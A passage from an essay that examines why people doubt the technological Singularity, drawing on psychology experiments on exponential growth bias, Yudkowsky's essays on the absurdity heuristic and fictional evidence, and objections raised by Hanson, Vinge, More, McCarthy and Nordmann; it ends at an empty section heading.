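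He was right about the mathematics, and his point weakens the chessboard as an illustration of "blowup". The number of grains rises 256-fold between the first square and the ninth, and 256-fold again between the thirty-third and the forty-first. The growth rate doesn't change halfway across the board, but the amounts become too large for the ruler to supply. Kurzweil had a better example, the growth of the internet. It grew from 20,000 nodes to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later, everyone noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years. The growth rate was the same both times, so people were surprised by the size the internet had reached.

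O'Regan's second and more damaging point was that steady exponential improvement, the kind he thought societies absorb easily, contains no singularity. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals goes on doing so indefinitely, and no date on the curve is special. A singularity requires the doubling time to shrink towards zero. Three curves show the difference, each starting at 1 with a growth constant k of 0.05 a year.

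| Year | Linear: dx/dt = k | Exponential: dx/dt = kx | Hyperbolic: dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The linear quantity gains the same amount every year, so x = 1 + kt. The exponential one gains the same percentage every year, so x = e^(kt), and it doubles every 13.9 years. The hyperbolic one grows by a percentage that rises with x, from 5% a year when x is 1 to 20% when x is 4. Its solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), whose denominator reaches zero at year 20. Its doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, the same halving pattern as in Yudkowsky's half-serious calculation about AI research.

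A forecaster who expects linear growth when growth is exponential will be about a quarter too low after 19 years. If the forecaster expects exponential growth and it is hyperbolic, the true value will be nearly eight times the forecast. Yet after five years the linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves stand at 1.25, 1.28 and 1.33, and with a little noise in the data neither believers nor sceptics could tell which one they were on.

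Even O'Regan's condition needs tightening, because shrinking doubling times lead to a singularity only if they shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves roughly this way. He accepted this, writing that mathematically there is no discontinuity and growth rates remain finite, and that the Singularity only looks like a rupture "from our currently limited perspective". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), by a critic of Kurzweil, takes the word "Singularity" in its mathematical sense, which does not fit the curve Kurzweil drew.

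### What the experiments found

Kurzweil based his claim about human intuition on conversations and published forecasts, but psychologists had tested something close to it long before 2001. They call the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate short series intuitively. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.72 times the last, so five steps later the series reaches 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

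*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises these results in a formula. If the true multiplier at each step is e^b, people behave as if it were αe^(βb), where α is a general willingness to give large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, a person multiplies by 1.22 instead of 2.72 at each step of the series above and ends near 400.

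When participants extrapolated exponential growth year by year, they applied the same multiplier at every step, so strictly speaking they were not thinking in a straight line. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers took this as evidence that people use the correct rule with the wrong parameters. If that is right, Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view" misdescribes the error, although the practical result is much the same.

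Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and warns researchers against citing it without checking it. The study's exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but other researchers have found the same bias with other methods.

In the 1977 study, 35 students in Utrecht extrapolated series that fell instead of rising, and they did far better. The best quarter of them gave essentially correct answers. The study's example is the series above in reverse, which falls from 22,026 through 8,103 and 2,981 to 403, and reaches 3 five steps later. Readers find that 3 much easier to believe than the 22,026 in the rising series. An advocate of the Singularity might therefore do better to describe the falling price of a calculation than the rising speed of computers.

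Supplying more data, however, may not help. In the 1978 study, 128 psychology students in Leiden saw three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve. The estimates from students who saw seven points were roughly a third as large as the estimates from those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the same stretch is divided into more points. Kurzweil's 49 machines could have had a similar effect on readers who tried to judge the trend by eye.

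The economists Stango and Zinman (2009) studied this bias in household finances. They defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* adopts. They measured it with a loan-interest question in a survey of American households, and found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments is paying about 35% a year, though many people would say 20%. Part of that mistake comes from forgetting that the borrower owes less every month, so loan questions don't test only how people understand growth. Savings questions are a cleaner test, and in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over forty years. At 7% interest, $100 would become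 $380 if it grew linearly, but about $1,500 with compounding.

People also seem unaware that they make this error. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports an experiment in which participants, who were paid for accuracy, strongly overestimated how good their answers were. This fits Kurzweil's complaint about people who agree that change is accelerating and then forecast as if it were not.

### The epidemic

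In the second half of March 2020, coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. During those weeks, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with American participants, published as *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020).

The first study asked participants for the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. On average, their answers rose in nearly a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Kurzweil had similarly said that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term, though he blamed the short-term error on leaving out necessary details. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the study linked to President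 Trump's remarks playing down the virus. Because participants were recalling recent news, their errors may partly reflect what they had read and whom they believed.

The other two studies tried to correct the bias. In one, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week followed the real curve more closely. In the last study, everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half gave one figure straight away. The others worked towards it in five three-day steps, one for each doubling, and their final estimates were 173% higher. In both studies the corrected group also supported social distancing more. These differences were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

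The last study is the most useful for the Singularity debate because both groups had the same facts. The people who answered immediately knew the doubling time but failed to use it, as Kurzweil had said people do with technology. A little guided arithmetic removed much of the difference. Lammers and colleagues noted that earlier attempts at correction had mostly failed, and suggested that people were more willing to learn this time because the threat was frightening and familiar. They also cited work indicating that Israelis who had lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1980s responded better to such corrections.

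Later experiments with graphs had similar results. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. Knowledge of mathematics reduced the error, and so did a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps upwards multiply the quantity by the same factor. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants judged 20 figures each during the epidemic and still underestimated the growth, mostly on ordinary scales. But participants in *Is my visualization better than yours?* underestimated growth on the ordinary scale and overestimated it on the logarithmic one. Kurzweil plotted his machines on a logarithmic scale, so some of his readers may have expected too much growth.

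Mann asked whether culture or the wiring of the brain causes the bias. People show it even when they are paid for correct answers or have advanced training in mathematics, so ignorance alone does not explain it. But the bias is weaker when the series is falling, when the problem is broken into intermediate steps, and when people have experience, which would be odd if the brain could not represent exponential growth.

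### From number series to technology

All this supports Kurzweil to the extent that people who know something doubles regularly will often underestimate where it ends up, and will be too sure of their answer. But the experiments didn't test whether technology behaves like this, because participants were told to assume that growth would continue. In the 1977 study, they had to say what would happen if nothing stopped the trend. In the 1978 study, they had to give the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Nobody can give a forecaster of technology that assurance, and a sceptic who doubts that growth will continue may still be good at extrapolating exponential series.

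Even a clean series of numbers can fit more than one rule. Wagenaar and Timmers worked out what someone would predict by fitting the simplest polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, to 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The polynomial passes through all five numbers, but four steps later it reaches 2,625, while the exponential curve reaches about 8,100. The experimenters counted 8,100 as the correct answer because they had generated the series from an exponential function, but nobody knows what function technology follows.

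Real processes also run into limits. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth have a limited carrying capacity, the largest amount that the surroundings can support, so a curve that flattens out may describe the long run better. In the epidemic, for example, the United States had about 200,000 cases by the end of March 2020. At the March rate, cases would have exceeded the country's population after eleven more doublings, or 33 days. The participants who worked step by step were closer to the right answer for the next fortnight, but the same method would have misled them badly by early May. Studies of intuition cannot settle whether computing or AI faces a similar limit, or how soon, because that is a question about the technology.

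A person can even accept that computing power grows exponentially and still be right to expect linear results from it. If every doubling of computing power improves a program's performance by the same fixed amount, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in performance. Kurzweil himself estimated that computing speed doubled every year but the overall rate of progress only every decade, so he did not think that one translated directly into the other. People who doubt that faster chips will produce equally rapid progress in intelligence are questioning the step from computing power to results.

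The bias explains even less of the doubt about an intelligence explosion. Correcting it would move someone from the first curve in the table to the second, raising their figure for year 19 from 1.95 to 2.59. To reach the third curve, they would also have to accept Good's feedback loop.

An interviewer could adapt the method of Lammers and colleagues to find out which kind of doubt a particular sceptic has. The interviewer would give the sceptic a doubling time for computing, ask them to assume that it will hold, and have them work out the result one doubling at a time. If the answer astonishes the sceptic and they change their forecast, they had probably been projecting a straight line. If they get the sum right and still don't expect the Singularity, they must have some other reason.

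## The view that people reject what sounds absurd, embarrassing or unwelcome

A person can picture the Singularity, calculate growth correctly and still refuse to believe in it. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with its author's astonishment at smart people who believe things he finds "preposterous". His two examples are the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky, whom he had interviewed in 2008. Believers in the Singularity have attributed such reactions to the strangeness of the idea, fear of looking foolish, or fear of the future it describes.

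### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky suggested that people treat the strangeness of a claim as evidence that it is false. He called this rule of thumb the absurdity heuristic. It would be the reverse of a habit psychologists had already studied, in which people judge how likely something is by how typical it seems.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment on judging probability by resemblance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 88 undergraduates about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If resemblance can lead people to break a rule of probability, it might also lead them to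 dismiss a sound argument about a machine that outthinks people at everything, because in 2007 such a machine resembled none that anyone had used.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to an absurdity when they could lose something by believing it. Someone who claims to have seen a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but someone who promises that a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold if you hand over your wallet is probably a thief. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a company that, he said, would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. His accusers called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". The Singularity Institute also asked the public for money, so this suspicion may have hurt its appeals more than it hurt the forecast itself. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups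 the same forecast and asking only one of them for a donation.

### When strangeness is good evidence

The glossary entry *Absurdity heuristic* on LessWrong, a website that now hosts many of Yudkowsky's essays, calls the heuristic "normally very useful". Most objects do not fall upwards, so a person who rejects every report of one that did will nearly always be right.

Yudkowsky described three situations in which the heuristic misleads. In the first, a person knows the underlying laws. A physicist can calculate how fast a helium balloon should rise, and should trust the calculation even though it seems odd for an object to go up. In the second, abstract evidence contradicts a familiar rule. For example, people reject studies that find no net benefit from extra medical spending because they take it for granted that medicine cures. In the third, the familiar rules stop holding. Yudkowsky thought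 this was usually true of the future, because the visible features of life change too much in fifty years to serve as a guide.

Nobody can calculate the arrival of superintelligence as a physicist calculates the rise of a balloon, and people can reasonably doubt I. J. Good's chain of improvements, in which each machine designs a better one. One commenter suggested that people distrust abstract reasoning because it seems more prone to error and overconfidence than direct impressions. Some of that distrust is fair for an argument like Good's. If the visible features of life are unstable, then a prediction's strangeness is only weak evidence against it, but that doesn't make any particular strange prediction true.

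Yudkowsky also claimed that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" had predicted the future so badly that they would have done better to say "I don't know". In *Stranger Than History*, also from 2007, he asked readers to imagine living in 1901 and having to choose between believing absurd statements he had made up and believing true ones about the modern world, including the universal speed limit in Einstein's theory of relativity.

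Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had picked only examples that came true. One wrote that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 "really were silly". Another pointed out that physicists had been discussing the contraction of moving objects since 1889, so an expert in 1901 might not have found relativity crazy. Yudkowsky agreed that a few specialists often see such things coming. He concluded that "surface absurdity counts for nothing" and that judging whether a future event is possible takes deep technical study.

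Plenty of bold predictions fail, so rejecting those that sound absurd is not always a mistake. According to ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century*, newspapers predicted that New York would have 30 million people, with commuters arriving from 500 miles away by submarine and personal airship. *Futurist predictions*, a blogger's review of well-known futurists, could give a percentage score to only three of those it drew from Wikipedia's list, and they had been right between 3% and 10% of the time. One person did the grading, and the scores cover all of the futurists' forecasts, not only the strange ones. Some of the failed predictions from 1900 did not sound strange at the time. For example, the American Secretary of the Navy expected war to be abolished, as many people did. A fair test of whether to reject predictions that sound absurd would take every forecast from a given year,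 record how strange people found each one at the time, and count how many of the strange ones came true.

Even with those counts, the verdict would depend on how unlikely people think a claim is when they call it "absurd". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described someone who assigns a 1% chance to each absurd claim when one in ten comes true. The table extends this example to other probabilities, for a forecaster who considers ten strange claims, exactly one of which comes true. One way to score the forecaster is by the probability they gave to that whole outcome, so a higher score is better.

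| Chance given to each claim | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.00098 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.0091 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 |

The forecaster who says 10% does best, as the commenter argued, but the one who says 1% still scores about nine times as well as the one who says "I don't know". In this example, Yudkowsky's claim holds only for people who are nearly certain, giving a chance below about one in a thousand. Someone who finds the Singularity absurd is therefore using the heuristic well if they mean that it is unlikely, but not if they mean that it cannot happen and their only reason is its strangeness.

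A person can also consistently expect a strange future while doubting each strange prediction, like the futurist who gave four technologies a 20% chance each. If a hundred strange developments each have an independent 5% chance of happening this century, the chance that none will happen is only 0.6%. Yudkowsky was right that the future is usually absurd by the standards of the past, but he needed separate arguments for superhuman AI to show that it will be absurd in the way he expected.

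### Reasoning from films

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalisation from fictional evidence, a term he first used in a talk in 2003, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that people seemed to recall the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as though it had happened on another planet and might happen here too, though he granted that hardly anyone takes the films for prophecy.

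Yudkowsky argued that even a careful science fiction writer is not forecasting, because a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes while a novelist has to choose one. To show this, he wrote a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. He had once treated fiction as evidence himself. In an argument about whether brain-computer links would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited an unimpressive character from one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending a fictional character.

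Psychologists have found that irrelevant information affects people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. The participants' median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 15, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a random number can shift people's estimates this way, a two-hour film can shift them far more.

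This may be true, but it does not obviously explain disbelief. An event that comes easily to mind usually seems more likely, and so does a story with more detail. In one study, one group of professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in American-Soviet relations than a second group gave to the break alone. By that logic, *The Terminator* should have made people overestimate the chance of a war with machines.

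Films could still cause disbelief indirectly. Yudkowsky complained that they frame the subject as entertainment and draw attention to armies of robots instead of to what a much more intelligent machine could do. Someone who rightly finds the robot armies far-fetched and drops the subject may think they have rejected the Singularity, even though they have never considered Good's argument. An experimenter could test this by showing some participants a clip from the film before they read Good's argument, then asking everyone how likely its conclusion is. The wheel-of-fortune experiments give no basis for predicting whether the clip would raise or lower their estimates.

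### Science as a literary genre

Yudkowsky met people who accepted the idea of AI that was less intelligent than humans, or even slightly more intelligent, but called strongly superhuman AI "pseudoscience". In *Science as Attire* (2007), he argued that they were judging each idea by the genre it resembled. An AI that runs a small company sounds like an article in *Wired*, while a vastly superhuman one sounds like apocalyptic literature. In his view, these critics had no theory of intelligence from which to calculate an upper limit, and did not realise they needed one.

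Yudkowsky drew a comparison with people who sneer at creationists but don't know what the theory of evolution rules out. In the X-Men films, a mutation gives the character Storm the power to throw lightning bolts. If biologists saw an organism acquire such a power in one generation, they would have to give up the modern theory of natural selection. Many people who say they believe in evolution see no problem with Storm, and he concluded that they wear the belief like a lab coat, to show which group they belong to.

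Yudkowsky offered only his own encounters as evidence. If he was right about AI, critics should judge a forecast differently when its style changes but its content does not. Researchers could test this by writing the same prediction as a business article and as a prophecy of doom, showing each version to different readers, and asking whether it was scientific. They could also ask critics for their reasons, because some may have a better reason than the forecast's genre.

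A commenter who signed as Gray Area suggested several outcomes that are compatible with present science but are not a Singularity in Vinge's sense. Human intelligence might lie close to a physical maximum. Each gain beyond human intelligence might take far more effort than the last. Or machines might surpass us easily but reach a limit long before they became incomprehensible. Gray Area thought that believers neglected these outcomes because the Singularity is more "vivid", which does not make it more likely.

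Yudkowsky welcomed these objections because they came "from within a model" rather than from a feeling about genre. He replied that physics allows a brain at least a million times faster than ours. He also thought intelligence was very unlikely to reach its limit just above the human level, since evolution had produced humans from ape ancestors without apparent difficulty, by making the brain about three times larger.

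This is a fair answer to the suggestion that humans are near the maximum, but a weaker answer to the other two, since neither requires a limit just above us. Returns could diminish gradually, or the limit could be ten times human ability and people could still partly understand the future. Yudkowsky said his own model of the mind gave him reason to expect progress beyond the human level through better software alone, but was too complicated to justify in a comment.

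Another commenter, Stuart, agreed that it is a disaster to learn science as a kind of magic, but argued that for people who will never study it, trusting scientists is an easy and sensible way to judge scientific claims. A layman accepts that moving clocks run slow, which is as strange as anything in transhumanism, because physicists vouch for it. In 2007 few scientists vouched for the Singularity, and a layman who called it pseudoscience for that reason was no more wrong than the experts he relied on.

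### Looking foolish

The experts, though, may have had their own reasons to keep quiet. In October 2001, list member Eugene Leitl joked that a forecaster who puts the Singularity in 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by escaping "into the home for the elderly, or into the dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies store frozen bodies. Yudkowsky called this a very important point. He wrote that some people plan for 2040 because they can't bear to look foolish, even though nine-tenths of the probability falls between 2005 and 2020. He didn't want to look foolish either, because his causes might lose support, but he was willing to call a date of 2050 "absurd" in public and risk being wrong. Five years later he described a similar estimate of his own, a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, as "complete gibberish".

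Leitl's joke was about believers who choose safe dates, not about people who reject the idea. It implies that forecasters place the great event just after the end of their own lives, which conflicts with Kelly's theory that they place it just before. A list of forecasters' ages and dates could show which is more common, but not their motives, because a late date may simply be an honest estimate. Chalmers, for example, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He noted that thinking in centuries instead of decades made the prediction "conservative rather than radical". But he justified the late date on technical grounds, saying that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

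Outsiders did laugh at the Extropians. In January 2001 Charlie Stross, a science fiction writer, asked why people associated Extropianism so closely with "unmitigated optimism" that some circles saw it as a joke. Yudkowsky replied that he took pride in pointing out clouds of doom. He added that journalists who called the Extropians a cult had not done their homework, and knew only that the group liked technology and that Max More lived in California. His complaint about journalists did not really answer Stross, who had asked about the movement's optimism. If Stross was right, people were laughing at the Extropians' tone, and a gloomier group with the same beliefs about machines might have been taken more seriously.

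Universities mostly ignored the subject. Chalmers thought this was a shame and suggested that "perhaps the highly speculative flavor" of the idea was responsible. Academics may have feared ridicule, though he did not say so, but they may also have thought that a speculative subject gave them nothing solid to work on.

Chalmers listed exceptions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom, Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec had all published on the subject. Chalmers had known these ideas since he was a student, but an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further about them. These examples show that academics could discuss the Singularity in public, but not how many others avoided it to protect their careers.

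The best evidence that people hide their alarm to avoid embarrassment comes from an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. Someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three, although the figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³) if each member had been as likely to act as a person alone. Of participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. The usual explanation is partly that each person leaves the problem to the others, and partly that people try to look calm while checking whether anyone else is alarmed, so everyone sees calm faces.

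Yudkowsky thought this might help explain why so few people acted on the risk of human extinction. But the participants could see the smoke, while people thinking about the Singularity have no such visible sign. The experiment also measured people's actions rather than their beliefs. A closer test would ask AI researchers for their forecasts twice, once anonymously and once with their names attached. If fear of ridicule was holding them back, the anonymous forecasts should be bolder. Yudkowsky, Stross and Chalmers were giving their impressions and did not make this comparison.

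### An unwelcome future

In September 2001 Samantha Atkins, another list member, warned that the movement was driving people away. J. R. Molloy had been dismissing consciousness, free will and similar ideas as "useless hypotheses". She told him that most people have no interest in learning that their minds, their individuality and human value are irrelevant, or in listening to anyone who says so. If accelerating technology and reason led to such conclusions, she argued, it would be very hard to persuade the public of their benefits. Yudkowsky objected that she had to show Molloy was wrong before she could reproach him for being impolitic.

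Yudkowsky and Atkins were discussing separate questions. He was right that an unpopular claim may be true, but she was explaining why people would not listen, and her explanation did not depend on whether Molloy was right. Her warning also concerned Molloy's philosophy more than the Singularity. Chalmers later set out the argument for superintelligence in terms of behaviour alone, so a person who believes machines can never be conscious can still accept it. If Atkins was right about the public, listeners should find the forecast more credible when the speaker leaves out Molloy's opinions, but she did not report testing this.

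In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, the futurist David Wood attributed rejection of the Singularity mainly to fear. He drew on Ernest Becker's argument in *The Denial of Death* that people build religions and cultures partly to numb their dread of dying. Wood thought that at least some critics felt a similar dread that superintelligence might destroy humanity or push it aside, and so welcomed any argument that AI was overhyped, that it was just another technology, or that someone could always switch it off. He thought some also hoped that the mind was more than a mechanism and might outlive the body, though he admitted that people rarely say this explicitly. He added that critics use enthusiasts' exaggerations as an excuse to ignore the whole subject.

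Wood cited no data on critics' fears, but there is evidence that people hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students put more effort into attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and this tendency was strongest among those who knew most about politics. Well-informed people on either side of the Singularity debate might do the same.

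Fear does not always lead to denial, either. Sullivan feared that machines would wipe him out and took the prospect seriously. The epidemic researchers thought that a frightening threat had made people more willing to accept a correction. A failure to prepare for disaster also doesn't prove that people are afraid to think about it. Many people who live on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance. The geographer Robert Kates thought this was because they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen.

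Wood believed that people could face the subject if they had a credible picture of how it might turn out well. This remedy would also make a good test of his theory. An experimenter could give everyone the same case for superintelligence, also give half of them a convincing account of how to control it, and then ask everyone how likely superintelligence is. The added account gives no new reason to expect superintelligence, so if it raises the estimates, fear was probably lowering them.

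Yudkowsky suggested that the horror of extinction might lead people to look for arguments that it won't happen. But he also reported, as an anecdote, that people who would never hurt a child could discuss the end of humanity with perfect calm, and sometimes remarked that perhaps the species did not deserve to survive. People this calm have little motive for denial. Yudkowsky thought they put the subject in the same category as novels and prophecies, where deaths do not count.

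## The view that disbelief is a reasoned judgement

Many people who doubted the Singularity knew the arguments for it well and explained where they thought those arguments failed. Some of the earliest objections came from transhumanists themselves. If the doubters had good reasons, their disbelief doesn't need to be explained by a failure of imagination, a miscalculation or a fear of ridicule.

### The 1998 symposium

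Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine anything critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, Vinge answered each of them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but were not among the thirteen. Those who commented included several transhumanists and science fiction writers, so they don't represent the general public, but they clearly didn't find the subject too strange to think about.

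Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". An equation that sends a quantity to infinity has usually left out something like friction, and adding it back keeps the quantity finite. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, since power supplies fail and people who are left behind resent those who pull ahead. He expected a small group to disappear from view while most of humanity barely noticed, and to still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but he suspected that some apparently immovable barriers were only misconceptions, and he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Benford had a good argument against a literal infinity, which Vinge had never predicted, but gave less reason to think that friction would keep the change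 small.

In his own comment, Hanson argued in more detail against the idea that smarter minds will produce still smarter minds ever faster. The idea works if making oneself 1% smarter is always equally hard, because each gain then makes the next one quicker. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually shrinks. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had in effect made chip designers much smarter, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder too. Hanson also argued that a faster or smarter workforce makes some production cheaper, which raises output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

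Vinge's main argument about speed was that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, so progress might look vertical to a human observer. Hanson replied on the list that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, while huge gains in computer speed over the last century had barely affected growth. Finney suggested that computers might still be too weak to make a difference, and that problem-solving could take off once their total power was millions of times humanity's. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, present trends implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

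Hanson then questioned Yudkowsky's calculation, in which AIs doing hardware research keep halving the time it takes computer speed to double. He asked why, if more thinking speeds up hardware this directly, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 had not done so. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback. He expected the Singularity because he thought he could build a superhuman AI himself within five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain and "a Manhattan Project", though nobody else could check this.

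Hanson also rejected the comparison between humans facing posthumans and goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so should be able to learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible.

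Even Max More, around whom the Extropians had formed, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he didn't think superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not yet made themselves smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, and it would need money and people's cooperation to change the world. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take decades or even centuries.

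Vinge, the Singularity's best-known prophet, remarked that most people he spoke to had the opposite difficulty: they doubted human-level AI but found the step beyond it easy to accept. He supplied an argument for their doubt, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", and he took it very seriously. If the effectiveness of software can grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount, and attempts to build anything more complex end in disaster. Later, on the list, he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and "no Singularity" as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

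Hanson had hoped to test Vinge's argument for rapid change, but Vinge restated his position as two points. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson wrote, and concluded that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of his concept and that Vinge was not willing to defend them. The economic objection therefore never received a full answer. It also did not refute either of Vinge's points, which a person could accept while expecting decades of fairly orderly change.

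### Whether progress has sped up

Kurzweil's case begins with the claim that progress is accelerating. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, denied this in a reply to Kurzweil that the online magazine Edge published in March 2002. He thought progress had changed human life faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. Crossing America took an expedition at the start of the nineteenth century, but by 1869 there was a railway. Anaesthetics, the telegraph and the germ theory of disease arrived in the same century. He thought people would find it much less stressful to give up the twentieth century's inventions for a month than the nineteenth's. McCarthy could reach this view without assuming that progress is linear.

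The philosopher Alfred Nordmann used his own family as evidence in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the first computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in that time. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had. One reader at first shared this impression, but decided he was wrong after listing the changes since about 1957, from pocket calculators to container shipping. This fits Kurzweil's idea that people get used to change and forget it. But the reader made no such list for the grandmother's lifetime, so he did not show that progress had accelerated.

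Nordmann's second argument works even if progress has accelerated. A curve's past rise doesn't guarantee that it will keep rising. Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a target and spent heavily to meet it, and the industry's engineers expected it to run into physical limits. Nordmann also described a forecast about devices that let people send signals to a computer directly from the brain. Users managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. If that trend continued, they would communicate as fast as people speak by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit. Removing that effort would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes, and the trend can't be used to predict when anyone will have that knowledge.

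Alexander Chislenko had raised a related problem in the 1998 symposium. Futurists had extrapolated population until it slowed down, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now moved on to computers. He suggested that people tend to pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on an argument about minds much more than on the growth trend in computing.

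One of Nordmann's critics wrote that a history of acceleration was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether people could build an AI that improves itself. Nordmann had cast doubt on the argument from accelerating change but had not addressed Good's argument. Another reader told him that people naturally think linearly rather than exponentially. Nordmann understood exponential growth, but he disputed whether technology in general was growing that way and whether such growth would continue.

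The other reply on Edge came from the journalist Forrest Sawyer, who objected to Kurzweil's claim that growing ever more intelligent is part of human "destiny". Sawyer thought this was closer to religious dogma than to biology, since bacteria have fared at least as well in evolution as humans have. He also thought the near future depended on people's decisions. These objections count against calling the Singularity inevitable, but they don't show that it won't happen.

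### Possible, but perhaps not soon

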